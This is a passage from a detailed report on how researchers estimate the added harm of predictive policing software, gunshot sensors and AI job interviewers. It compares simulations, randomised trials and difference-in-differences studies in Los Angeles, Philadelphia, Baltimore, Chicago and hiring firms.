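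They also propose correcting the forecast by discarding some of the crimes the officer finds before updating it. If the software sends the officer to one district 90% of the time, the police would discard 90% of the crimes the officer finds there and 10% of those the officer finds in the other district. In their simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. The correction assumes that recorded crime tracks true crime wherever police look or residents call.

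### The missing baseline

Neither study compares the software with the policing it replaced. Lum and Isaac compare PredPol's patrols with estimated drug use, and then with PredPol's own forecasts without the extra 20%. Ensign and colleagues compare them with an ideal allocation that no police force could calculate, since nobody knows the true crime rates. Both studies show that a forecast can send patrols to the wrong places. How much the software adds also depends on where a sergeant or crime analyst would have sent them.

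Lum and Isaac acknowledge that human analysts often used the same records, in many cases with unequal results. Oakland's lopsided drug arrests came from ordinary policing. The urn model applies equally to software and to a commander who sends patrols in proportion to the pins on a map.

### Crimes that residents report

Brantingham and colleagues, who include founders of PredPol, object that patrol forecasts mostly use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, robbery and assault, so any loop would lead towards places where residents call for help. General figures in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) support them on the source of the records, with victims and witnesses accounting for around 80% of crime reports and police on the scene for about 6%. By the urn formula, a loop with that mix would be weak.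 Drug offences, however, rarely have a victim who calls the police. PredPol's maker advised against forecasting them, but The Markup found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey.

Residents' crime reports can bias forecasts even without feedback from patrols, because reporting rates differ between districts. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents, which showed how often people in each district were victims and how often they told the police. The forecasting model received only the crimes that residents would have reported. It moved hot spots from districts with high crime and little reporting to districts with medium or high crime and more reporting, so some places got too many patrols and others too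 few. A simple moving average of past crimes also predicted too few hot spots in low-reporting districts, so switching from the average to the forecast might have changed little.

Policing can also change how often people report crime. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites an estimate by Matthew Desmond and colleagues that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Steven Levitt, whom Isaac also cites, found that 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household larceny. Heavy patrols could therefore raise or lower a neighbourhood's score, depending on how officers behave. The urn model assumes that patrols do not affect reporting.

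### Forecasting against hot spots policing in Baltimore

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, supplied the missing baseline by comparing predictive policing with hot spots mapping in Baltimore, where police began using forecasting software around 2018. They treated the city's crime records as the true crimes and simulated 300 days from 1 January 2019 under three ways of choosing patrols: PredPol's formula, hot spots mapping based on the past month's crimes, and hot spots mapping based on a year or more of crimes.

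Each day the method assigned officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers would detect 75% on average. Detected crimes went into the records used for the next day's assignment. The researchers ran each method 20 times in each of eight scenarios, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the share of crimes that residents reported (40% or none), and the records used (all crimes or only aggravated assaults).

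In the simulations, accuracy was the share of crimes that patrols detected. Racial bias was measured as the gap between mostly Black and mostly White neighbourhoods, first in their average share of officers and then in officers relative to crime. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, showed how unequally officers were distributed across all neighbourhoods, whatever the residents' race.

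All three methods showed bias and feedback. Averaged over the 300 days, forecasting was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios. It had the smallest racial gap in officer shares in five, and the smallest gap in officers relative to crime in six. Long-term mapping had the largest racial gaps in most scenarios, and short-term mapping was the most unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight.

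Forecasting also got worse over time in more scenarios than the other methods on most measures:

| Scenarios out of eight in which | Forecasting | Short-term mapping | Long-term mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods grew | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime grew | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in officer shares grew | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy fell | 5 | 6 | 3 |

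On most measures, the bias also grew faster under forecasting. The exception was the racial gap in officer shares, which grew fastest under short-term mapping in five scenarios. Forecasting was the most accurate method in four scenarios on the first day, but long-term mapping was the most accurate in six by the last day. Semsar and colleagues warn that a longer simulation could also reverse the ranking on fairness.

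The direction of the bias depended on which crime records PredPol used. When it used only aggravated assaults, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods as the days passed. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and the places it over-policed most often included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations. As patrols moved from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, some racial gaps narrowed for a while and could later widen in the opposite direction.

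These results are the best simulated evidence of what forecasting adds, and they mostly favour the software in the first 300 days. But they show only how often each method came first, not by how much, and all eight scenarios use the same city. The 50% detection rate is also much higher than patrols could realistically expect, and in half of the scenarios residents report nothing. Both choices strengthen the feedback loop, so the simulation probably overstates how fast bias would grow with ordinary burglary reports. The baseline is also a formula, whereas a real commander might overrule a hot spots map, for better or worse.

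### Patrol numbers, run length and deterrence

When patrols are few, most places produce no patrol records, and this alone can create hot spots. Semsar and colleagues discuss a simulation by Adriane Chapman and colleagues (2022), in which crime was random and evenly spread but police went only to the ten highest-ranked areas. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days, but none formed without feedback. Semsar and colleagues point out that even if the formula had ranked every area equally, only ten would have received police, so the shortage of patrols may explain the result as well as the formula does.

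The length of a simulation matters because a small bias can compound over time. But crime patterns change over a long run, which makes it hard to tell whether patrols moved because of feedback or because crime moved. Semsar and colleagues stopped at 300 days for this reason.

Neither the Oakland nor the Baltimore simulation includes deterrence, although police use these maps to deter crime. If a patrol car prevents burglaries, fewer burglaries enter the records, that area's score falls and the software sends patrols elsewhere. The loop would then weaken or even reverse. The simulations can't estimate how strong this effect is, because the researcher has to choose its strength beforehand.

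### Where PredPol's real predictions fell

In 2021, The Markup published an analysis of 5.9 million real PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties, which the company had left on an unsecured server. Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas than of the whole jurisdiction in 32 of the 38, low-income households in 27, and White residents in only eight. The company replied that people in those areas reported crime at a higher rate. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites both The Markup's analysis and *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* as evidence of risk.

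The analysis is good evidence of a disparity in where the software predicted crime, but not in where officers patrolled. Most departments refused to release records of how officers responded. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to less than 2% of predictions, though they may be incomplete. In the 11 departments that provided arrest data, the arrest rate in predicted areas was the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day.

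The predictions also do not show where police would have gone without them. In all 11 departments, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per person than the jurisdiction as a whole, so officers might have patrolled many of them anyway. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, stopped paying for the software, which a spokesman called "a system to tell us what we already knew". The Markup concluded that the software at best reproduced existing policing and at worst would reinforce it. If the software only reproduced existing policing, it would add almost nothing to the harm, however large the disparity in its predictions.

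Patrol counts also don't measure whether patrols harm the people who live nearby, since a patrol may bring unjustified stops or prevent a burglary. One of PredPol's founders led a simulation for Indianapolis in which the formula would have sent patrols to Latino residents at two to four times the rate for White residents. The researchers found a version that narrowed the gap but was somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it. According to The Markup, its chief executive said the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

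Simulations cannot show what officers do when they reach a box, or whether they go there at all. That requires data on real patrols, such as arrests near actual PredPol boxes or results from the Los Angeles trial, which randomly determined each day whether officers received a map from the software or from a human analyst.

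## Randomised experiments in policing and hiring

In a randomised field experiment, chance decides which people, places or days an organisation handles with the AI system and which it handles without it. If there are enough of them, the two groups will be alike on average in every other respect, including things nobody records, such as how well an applicant talks. Researchers can then learn from the comparison group how officers would have patrolled or whom recruiters would have hired without the system. Apart from chance variation, any difference in harm between the two groups is the system's marginal contribution.

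A drawback of randomised experiments is that each result comes from one organisation over a few months. Officers can ignore a map and recruiters can overrule a score, so most trials measure the combined effect of the tool and how staff used it. If a trial finds no effect, the tool may be harmless, or staff may have ignored it.

### Two patrol maps in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles police tested the formula behind PredPol against their own crime analysts. Each day an analyst marked twenty boxes on one map, the software marked twenty on another, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The officers did not know that the maps came from two sources.

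The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. When officers spent an average amount of time in the boxes, crime fell by 7.4% with the software's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that the software did better.

Brantingham and colleagues later examined whom officers had arrested during the trial. The table adds up their counts of Black, Latino and White people arrested in the three divisions, scaled so that both maps cover the same number of days.

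| | Analyst's map | Software's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Latino | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| White | 11.8% | 9.8% |

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests, across the divisions or inside the boxes. The division-wide result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 3% of arrests happened inside the boxes on the analysts' days and 6% on the software's days, so the choice of map could hardly affect the overall make-up. Even if everyone arrested in the software's boxes had been Black, the Black share of all arrests would have been about 43% instead of 41%.

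The arrests inside the boxes are more informative, but there were few of them. Officers arrested about twice as many people in the software's boxes as in the analysts', and the Black share of those arrests was 7 percentage points higher. With so few arrests, the gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real shift towards Black residents. Total arrests hardly changed, so the extra arrests in the software's boxes seem to have been offset by fewer elsewhere.

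Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better forecasting, because the software's boxes also contained about twice as much recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions and lower under the software's map in the third, Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%). One weakness of this adjustment is that the crime count covers all types of offence, probably including some that officers discovered themselves. If officers in a box search more people and find more drugs, both arrests and recorded crimes go up, and the ratio may stay the same.

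Equal proportions under the two maps would not show that either map was fair. The analysts also worked with police records, so both maps may have sent officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods more often than crime there justified. In the Southwest division, 66% of the people arrested on the analysts' days were Black, and 67% on the software's days. The trial suggests that the software made little difference to that figure, but it cannot show whether 66% was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the arrests themselves were biased.

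Arrests also make up only 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public, which number about 1.5 million a year. Brantingham and colleagues consider it improbable that stops and searches rose while arrests did not. But unjustified stops tend to end without an arrest, so arrest records are a poor way to detect them.

The trial also could not detect the feedback loop that the simulations predicted. Each division switched between the software's maps and the analysts' from day to day, so the crimes officers recorded while using either map were available to both. If the software had distorted the records, the analysts would have had the same distorted records. Testing for feedback would require giving some divisions the software's maps and others the analysts' for a year or more.

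Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and are directors of the company, as they and their colleagues disclose in the paper. These ties don't affect the randomisation. They matter more for the choice of outcomes, because the trial was meant to measure crime and forecasting accuracy, and the researchers chose the arrest comparisons afterwards.

### Patrol cars in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomised whole police districts instead of days. A program called HunchLab marked three boxes per district for each eight-hour shift. The researchers divided twenty districts into four groups of five:

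- officers had no access to the software and policed as usual;
- officers heard about the boxes at roll-call and went there when they could;
- a marked patrol car also spent its shift in and around the boxes;
- an unmarked car with plain-clothes officers did so instead.

The trial covered property crime for three months in 2015 and, after a new random draw, violent crime for three months that winter.

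With marked cars, property crime in the patrolled areas was 31% lower than in the districts without the software. But the numbers were small, and the results were compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of almost 80%. Roll-call briefings and unmarked cars made no clear difference. Violent crime was higher in the districts with briefings and in those with marked cars, but the five comparison districts had only 24 violent crimes in the forecast areas over the three months, so a few incidents could change the result.

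The trial cannot show whether any effect came from the forecast or from the police car. No group of districts sent a marked car to places that a sergeant had picked, and a car that stays on the same few blocks all day might deter thieves even if software didn't choose those blocks. Ratcliffe and colleagues say they wanted to test ways of responding to forecasts and that assessing the software was secondary. They also put HunchLab at a disadvantage by making it mark three boxes in every district, including quiet ones. The roll-call group comes closest to a test of the forecast alone, since it involved no extra car, but nobody tracked how often those officers visited the boxes.

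The trial measured only crime, so it does not show whether the patrols led to more unjustified stops or whom officers stopped. Marked cars might have prevented burglaries and also led officers to question more residents on their own street, and a risk assessment would need both figures.

### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

Researchers have run much larger trials in hiring, because employers handle thousands of similar applications and each one can be randomised separately. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits staff for other companies. The study randomly assigned applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

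The voice agent combined a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice, and it told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a standardised test, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to make an offer. The firm received 70,884 applications, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 randomly assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

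Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of the applicants in the human group and 9.73% of those in the AI group, a rise of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's own recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on interview quality, offers and retention. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revised version of the paper, adds that the people hired were no less productive.

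Ten more offers per 1,000 applicants is a net change, so some applicants may still have lost out. By the bounds explained earlier, between 0 and 87 of every 1,000 applicants would have received an offer after a human interview but not after an AI one. They probably include some of the roughly 5% of applicants who ended the AI interview because they were unwilling to talk to a machine, and some of the 7% whose interviews were affected by technical problems with the agent.

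The trial also changed two things at once, who conducted the interview and whether the recruiter judging it had conducted it. Recruiters in the human group judged applicants they had interviewed themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews they had not conducted. The AI group gave interviews higher scores but relied less on them and more on the language test. Some of the gain may therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which an employer could also do with two people. A third group, with one recruiter interviewing and another deciding, would have shown how much of the gain depended on the AI.

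When applicants could choose between the AI and a person, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. An employer that offers this choice therefore could not learn the AI's effect by comparing the two groups, because the applicants in them would differ.

### Reported and measured discrimination

In a survey after the interviews, 5.98% of respondents in the human group reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% in the AI group. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, he sees this as a sign that the AI interviewers avoided some of the biases that other studies have found in AI. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on applicants' own reports.

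To measure discrimination, researchers would compare how often recruiters made offers to equally qualified men and women after each kind of interview. The result can differ from the bias that applicants perceive. An applicant may suspect bias where there was none, and a woman who had a friendly conversation may never learn that the recruiter marked her down. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* reports that there was no evidence of discrimination by the human recruiters and that perceived bias shaped applicants' behaviour.

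If that is correct, the AI mainly reduced the feeling of unfair treatment. This is useful because people who expect bias may not apply. But human recruiters made the decisions in both groups, so a recruiter who preferred men could still reject a woman after an AI interview. She would also have less reason to suspect bias, because she would never have spoken to the person who rejected her.

PSG Global Solutions supplied the data but had no part in the analysis, which the researchers had registered in advance. After the study, Jabarian became the firm's Chief AI Economist, an unpaid advisory post.

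### Thirty-five places on a shortlist

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, tested an AI interviewer that has more influence over hiring than the one in the Philippines, because it largely determines whom recruiters consider. The company micro1, which makes the software, advertised a junior software developer job. The paper's July 2025 version counts 36,862 applicants. A later version excludes everyone who applied more than once, leaving 34,493.

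The experiment randomly assigned 30% of the applicants to the usual process, in which recruiters looked at resumes and a score that software calculated from keywords. The other 70% were invited to a 30-to-40-minute interview with a language model, and recruiters saw a report on their skills. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. One hiring manager then interviewed all the finalists without knowing how they had been selected.

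Of the 35 finalists from the AI process, 19 (54%) passed the interview, compared with 12 of 35 (34%) from the usual process. A gap this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, though it is statistically significant after adjusting for the finalists' characteristics. The result is less certain than the tens of thousands of applicants might suggest, because it depends on only 70 interviews.

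A companion experiment gives firmer evidence. All the applicants had done the AI interview, and the experiment randomised only whether the recruiter saw the report. Among 140 finalists for four junior technical roles, the pass rate was 29% when recruiters had not seen the report and 17.5 percentage points higher when they had. The two groups of recruiters chose from similar applicants, so the gain must come from the information in the report.

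The shortlists in both experiments had a fixed length, so each applicant the AI process added displaced another, and the number of rejections could not fall. To see who gains, Aka and colleagues compared each applicant's rank by AI score with their rank by resume score. The third of applicants who rose most were 24 years old on average and had 2.7 years of experience, while the third who fell most were 27 and had 5.6 years. Those who rose most also had much lower resume scores and were less likely to hold a master's degree.

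The AI interview may have shifted rejections from beginners to people with longer resumes. That is not necessarily discrimination, since skill is relevant and resumes can mislead. Of those who completed the interview, 21% had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An outside developer who checked 60 transcripts agreed with the AI's ratings in 96% of cases. But nobody measured how the people hired performed at work, so it is unclear whether the newly rejected would have been better or worse employees than those who replaced them.

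The AI process also excluded people before anyone assessed them. Only a quarter of those invited completed the interview. Recruiters could have picked from the other 19,133 but in practice ignored them. Women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours on interviews for every hour the recruiters saved, and most applicants got nothing for that time.

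The trial provides limited evidence about AI's marginal contribution for two reasons. Its baseline already included software that scored resumes, so it compared two ways of using AI, and two of the four authors work for micro1.

### Recorded interviews and the women who left

AI interviewers respond to what applicants tell them, but in a cheaper format, applicants record answers to fixed questions without an interviewer. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to this format or one of two alternatives.

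Applicants in the control group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested, and 85% did. In a small group invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, compared with 40% of the group asked to record their answers. Among applicants in the top quarter by CV score, 89% continued in the control group, but only 40% did in the recorded group.

In the control group, men and women were about equally likely to continue, but women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. The remaining pool was about 5 points more male than the control group's, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

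The experiment also tested whether AI caused the drop in completion. The researchers told half of the recorded group that an AI would assess their answers and the other half that people would. Completion was 3 percentage points lower in the AI half, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the deterrent effect therefore came from the recording, and an employer with human assessors would have lost nearly as many applicants. AI may still contribute indirectly, since cheap scoring makes it practical to ask every applicant for a recording.

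In a separate survey experiment with 606 people, those who imagined being invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% among those who imagined a live interview. They also rated the process as less fair. People who thought more applicants had been invited, or who rated the process as less fair, said they were less likely to complete the interview.

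Avery and colleagues then had 1,019 completed interviews scored twice, by professional recruiters and by a commercial AI tool that many large companies use. Each person therefore has both scores, as in the silent comparisons described earlier. Compared with the recruiters, the AI scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher, applicants from underrepresented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic) 0.21 higher, and men 0.15 lower. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists drawn from the AI's scores than on those drawn from the recruiters' scores, and the share of people from underrepresented minorities was over 7 points higher.

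The AI rated women 0.25 standard deviations above men, while the recruiters rated them 0.11 below, and from this gap alone either could be biased. Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found that the AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job or reached a senior role. These outcomes depend on other employers, some of whom may discriminate against women. But such discrimination would make a tool that favours women look less accurate, so the AI's better predictions are harder to dismiss.

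Another difference is that the AI read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the applicants. Recruiters who read the same transcripts might also have scored women higher, in which case the employer would only need to hide the recordings from them. This comparison is with recruiters who see or hear applicants, which is common practice but not the only alternative to AI.

The recorded interview made things worse for women at one stage, and the AI scoring made things better for them at the next. Someone who studied only the shortlists would conclude that automation helped women and would miss those who had already left. The two figures cannot simply be offset against each other, because both shortlists came from the reduced pool. To measure the overall effect, the researchers would have had to compare the final shortlist with one from live interviews scored by recruiters,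 but the live group had only 94 people.

### People alone, people with software, software alone

A person made the final decision in most of these trials. A full comparison would cover people working alone, people working with the software, and the software alone. Trials seldom include the software alone, because law or caution usually rules it out. Two experiments outside policing, hiring and lending show why the choice of comparison matters.

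*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial covering 4,681 children at a US child protection agency, where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to end up in foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose teams had access to the score, although the number of investigations stayed the same.

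The teams did not simply follow the score. They were hardly more likely than before to investigate children with high scores, and the notes suggest that workers paid more attention to recent changes in the family. A researcher who had tested only the score's accuracy, or counted how often workers followed it, would have missed the benefit. The agency could not let the software decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how that would have turned out and concluded that it would probably have done worse than workers with the score. Randomisation directly supports the comparison between workers with and without the score, but the comparison with the software alone also rests on their assumptions.

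Adherence, the share of AI recommendations that the human decision-maker follows, needs a baseline just as harm does. In the Dane County trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the bail formula's recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The trial involved only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, and another judge might have deferred more.

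### Randomised trials in lending

Researchers have also run randomised trials in lending. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared automated with human underwriting of car loans. Costello, Down and Mehta studied what happens when lenders have discretion to depart from a credit model, which reverses the usual comparison by adding human judgment to a model.

Profits and defaults, which lenders care about most, are not enough to measure wrongful refusals. A system can lower the default rate by refusing more people, including many who would have repaid. Comparing the number of repaid loans in each randomised group avoids this problem, as in the earlier invented example of 2,000 applicants. If the lender knows the applicants' race, it can make the same comparison within each racial group to see who benefited.

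## Natural experiments in policing

Police forces seldom choose at random which districts get a new tool, but they often introduce tools district by district, change their settings on a particular day, or switch them off when a contract ends. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment if the reasons for it were unrelated to how the outcome would have changed anyway. These studies can follow a whole city for years, which the trials in Los Angeles and Philadelphia did not. But without randomisation, researchers have to argue that their comparison is fair.

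### How difference-in-differences works

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change over time where police introduced or removed a system, and subtract the change over the same time where they did not:

effect = (after − before, where the system changed) − (after − before, elsewhere)

Suppose officers in one district make 100 unjustified stops in the year before they get a forecasting tool and 130 in the year after. In a neighbouring district without the tool, unjustified stops rise from 80 to 100. Comparing the first district with its own past, or with its neighbour in the second year, suggests that the tool added 30 stops. Difference-in-differences subtracts the neighbour's increase from the first district's, which gives (130 − 100) − (100 − 80), or 10.

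The answer is right only if stops in the first district would also have risen by 20 without the tool. This is the common trends assumption, which allows the two districts to start at different levels but requires them to follow the same trend. Nobody can check this directly, because it concerns something that did not happen. Researchers usually check whether stops in the two districts moved together before the change. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but the trends could still have diverged later.

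The assumption also depends on how one measures a trend. Stops in the neighbouring district rose by 20, or 25%. If stops in the first district would also have risen by 25% without the tool, they would have reached 125, and the tool added only 5. The choice of measure matters most when the two districts start with very different numbers of stops, as they often do, because police tend to put new equipment where crime is worst.

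### Patrol boxes that officers stopped seeing

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) studied a US jurisdiction of more than a million people whose police used PredPol, the patrol software that the simulations copied. The software marked 24 boxes per district for each shift, and officers had instructions to patrol them between calls. On 20 November 2019 the police added home and business burglaries to the day shift's forecast, which until then had used car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies, assaults and reports of shots fired. The official in charge told Jabri that the change came about randomly. Officers received the same kind of map as before, but some of the boxes were in different places.

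PredPol kept computing the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could see where the software would have sent officers if nothing had changed. Officers' maps showed these boxes before 20 November, but afterwards showed them only if the new forecast also picked them. Jabri compared crime in the old boxes before and after the change, adjusting for the new boxes, each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes, and anything that affected a whole district at the time.

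When a box appeared on the map, serious property and violent crime there fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. The data are compatible with anything from almost no fall to a fall of nearly 6.

To check whether thieves had moved to the next street, Jabri repeated the calculation for each box together with the eight boxes around it. If they had, the total for the nine boxes would have stayed about the same, but it fell by 4.8 per 1,000. Crime could still have moved further away.

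Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went. Calls reporting gunfire roughly doubled, and Jabri inferred from this that officers had visited the boxes. Officers may have heard shots and called them in, or residents may have been more willing to report them with police nearby.

These results also matter for the feedback loop. The forecast uses reports of gunfire, so the extra reports would raise a box's score. But it also uses assaults, robberies and thefts, and patrols prevented five or six times as many of those as there were extra gunfire reports. The deterrence that the simulations left out therefore probably lowered the later scores of the boxes that officers visited in this jurisdiction.

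### A wider gap without more arrests

Jabri then estimated how the patrols affected arrests of each racial group. The table shows arrests for serious violent crime inside the boxes, per 1,000 boxes per shift.

| | Box not on the map | Estimated effect | Box on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.91 |
| White people | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Hispanic people | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.11 |

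Without the patrols, officers would have arrested 2.4 Black people for every White person. With them, the ratio was about 12 to 1. The ratio rose because arrests of White people fell, while arrests of Black people hardly changed. But a study that reported only the ratio would suggest a large added harm to Black residents.

The numbers are small, which is a reason for caution. The fall in arrests of White people is statistically significant, but the racial difference in the effects is only borderline significant. When Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, that difference became clearer. Arrests of Black people also rose by 0.47 per 1,000, though that rise could easily be due to chance.

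An unchanged number of arrests can also hide a harm. If the patrols deterred violence by Black and White residents equally, arrests of both groups should have fallen. Because arrests of Black people did not fall, officers would then have arrested some whom they would otherwise have left alone. Jabri's data cannot show whether this happened, because they do not identify who was deterred.

The patrols seem to have reduced arrests of both Black and White people for serious property crime, with a larger drop in numbers for Black people (0.89 per 1,000) than for White people (0.55). But reported traffic incidents rose by about 0.8 per 1,000 from an average of 1.7. Arrests of Black people in these incidents also rose, while arrests of White and Hispanic people did not clearly change. This is the study's best evidence that the software caused new harm, because officers have wide discretion over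 whom to stop in traffic. However, both increases are only marginally significant, and Jabri could not tell which arrests were unjustified.

Jabri measured the effect of telling officers to patrol a box, not of using software to choose the box. Officers who stopped visiting the old boxes went to new ones, so adding up these figures would not give a citywide total.

As a check, Jabri compared boxes that just made the list of 24 with boxes that just missed it, and found a larger fall of about 5 crimes per 1,000. But Jabri did not have PredPol's risk scores and had to reconstruct them with a neural network trained on past crimes to predict which boxes PredPol would pick. The network was right 92% of the time, and Jabri dropped the boxes it got wrong. Many of these were probably borderline cases, which a threshold comparison relies on.

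### Gunshot sensors and the officers they occupy

Gunshot detection both directs officers' work and adds to it. ShotSpotter, the dominant system, uses about 20 acoustic sensors per square mile, fixed to buildings and street lights. Its software locates each loud bang and classifies it with machine learning, and a reviewer at the company checks the recording before the police receive an alert. The company, now called SoundThinking, promises that this takes less than a minute on average.

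Gunshot sensors are sold mainly on the grounds that residents report little gunfire. Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac estimated from sensor data in Washington, DC, and Oakland that only 12% of gunfire incidents led to an emergency call. Their figure counts every alert as a real gunshot, so the true share would be higher if some alerts were false alarms.

Chicago extended the system to 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, starting with those that had the most gun violence. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) used the staggered rollout to study how quickly police answered other emergencies. After the sensors arrived, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. Officers reached the scene 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

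An earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), put the dispatch delay at 23% and gave the underlying figures for Priority 1 calls, which involve threats to life, injury or major loss of property. Dispatchers had taken about five minutes on average to send an officer, and officers about 13 minutes to arrive, so dispatch slowed by roughly one minute and arrival by nearly two. About 3% of these calls led to an arrest, so a 9% fall in arrests means about three fewer per 1,000 calls. The entire fall was on calls that did not involve guns.

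The delays seem to come from the extra work of answering alerts. Police answered about 70 alerts a day across the city, and each occupied about three officers for around 20 minutes, which took about 75 hours of officers' time a day. Dispatch was delayed by 27% on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, compared with 14% on better-staffed days. Each additional alert in a district was associated with a dispatch delay of 6 seconds. This association is weaker evidence than the comparison between districts, because a violent day could produce both more alerts and, for other reasons, slower responses.

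The common trends assumption looks plausible here, since response times in the two groups of districts showed no sign of diverging in the year before the sensors arrived. There are three weak points:

- Officers failed to record their arrival for about 45% of calls, although the dispatch times are complete.
- Chicago opened new data centres with patrol forecasting software at about the same time, on average 73 days apart. Topper and Ferrazares adjusted for these and found much the same delays.
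- The estimates were no longer clear when they left out the districts that never got sensors and compared early adopters only with later ones. They put this down to losing about half the data.

### Faster to gunfire, no fewer shootings

The sensors did help with calls about gunfire. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence in Kansas City and Chicago* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) used GPS data from patrol cars to compare responses to alerts with responses to 911 calls. In Kansas City, officers going to reports of shots fired took 267 seconds after an alert and 391 after a call. In Chicago, they took 139 seconds after an alert and 149 after a call. These times start when the car comes within 500 metres of the scene, so they leave out any wait for a free officer. Alerts in Kansas City also came a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call, according to Piza's Vital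 City article *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*.

In *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024) compared areas with sensors to a synthetic control, a weighted mix of places without sensors that had similar crime beforehand. They found no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or other serious gun crimes, though police in the covered districts recovered more guns. The results in Kansas City were similar, except that residents there made 22% fewer calls about shots fired. Police did not solve a larger share of shootings in either city.

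The choice of comparison areas matters a good deal. The team's earlier report estimated that Chicago's covered areas had about 16 more fatal and 78 more non-fatal shootings than their controls. It matched individual street segments, while the published study matched whole police districts. Chicago had expanded the system after a surge in shootings in 2016, so equally violent places without sensors are hard to find. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* notes that many studies of the technology have wide margins of error and cannot rule out small benefits.

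In Chicago, then, the harm moved from one group of people to another. An officer was more likely to come when someone was shot on a street where nobody called the police, but people who called about a fight or a break-in in the same district waited longer.

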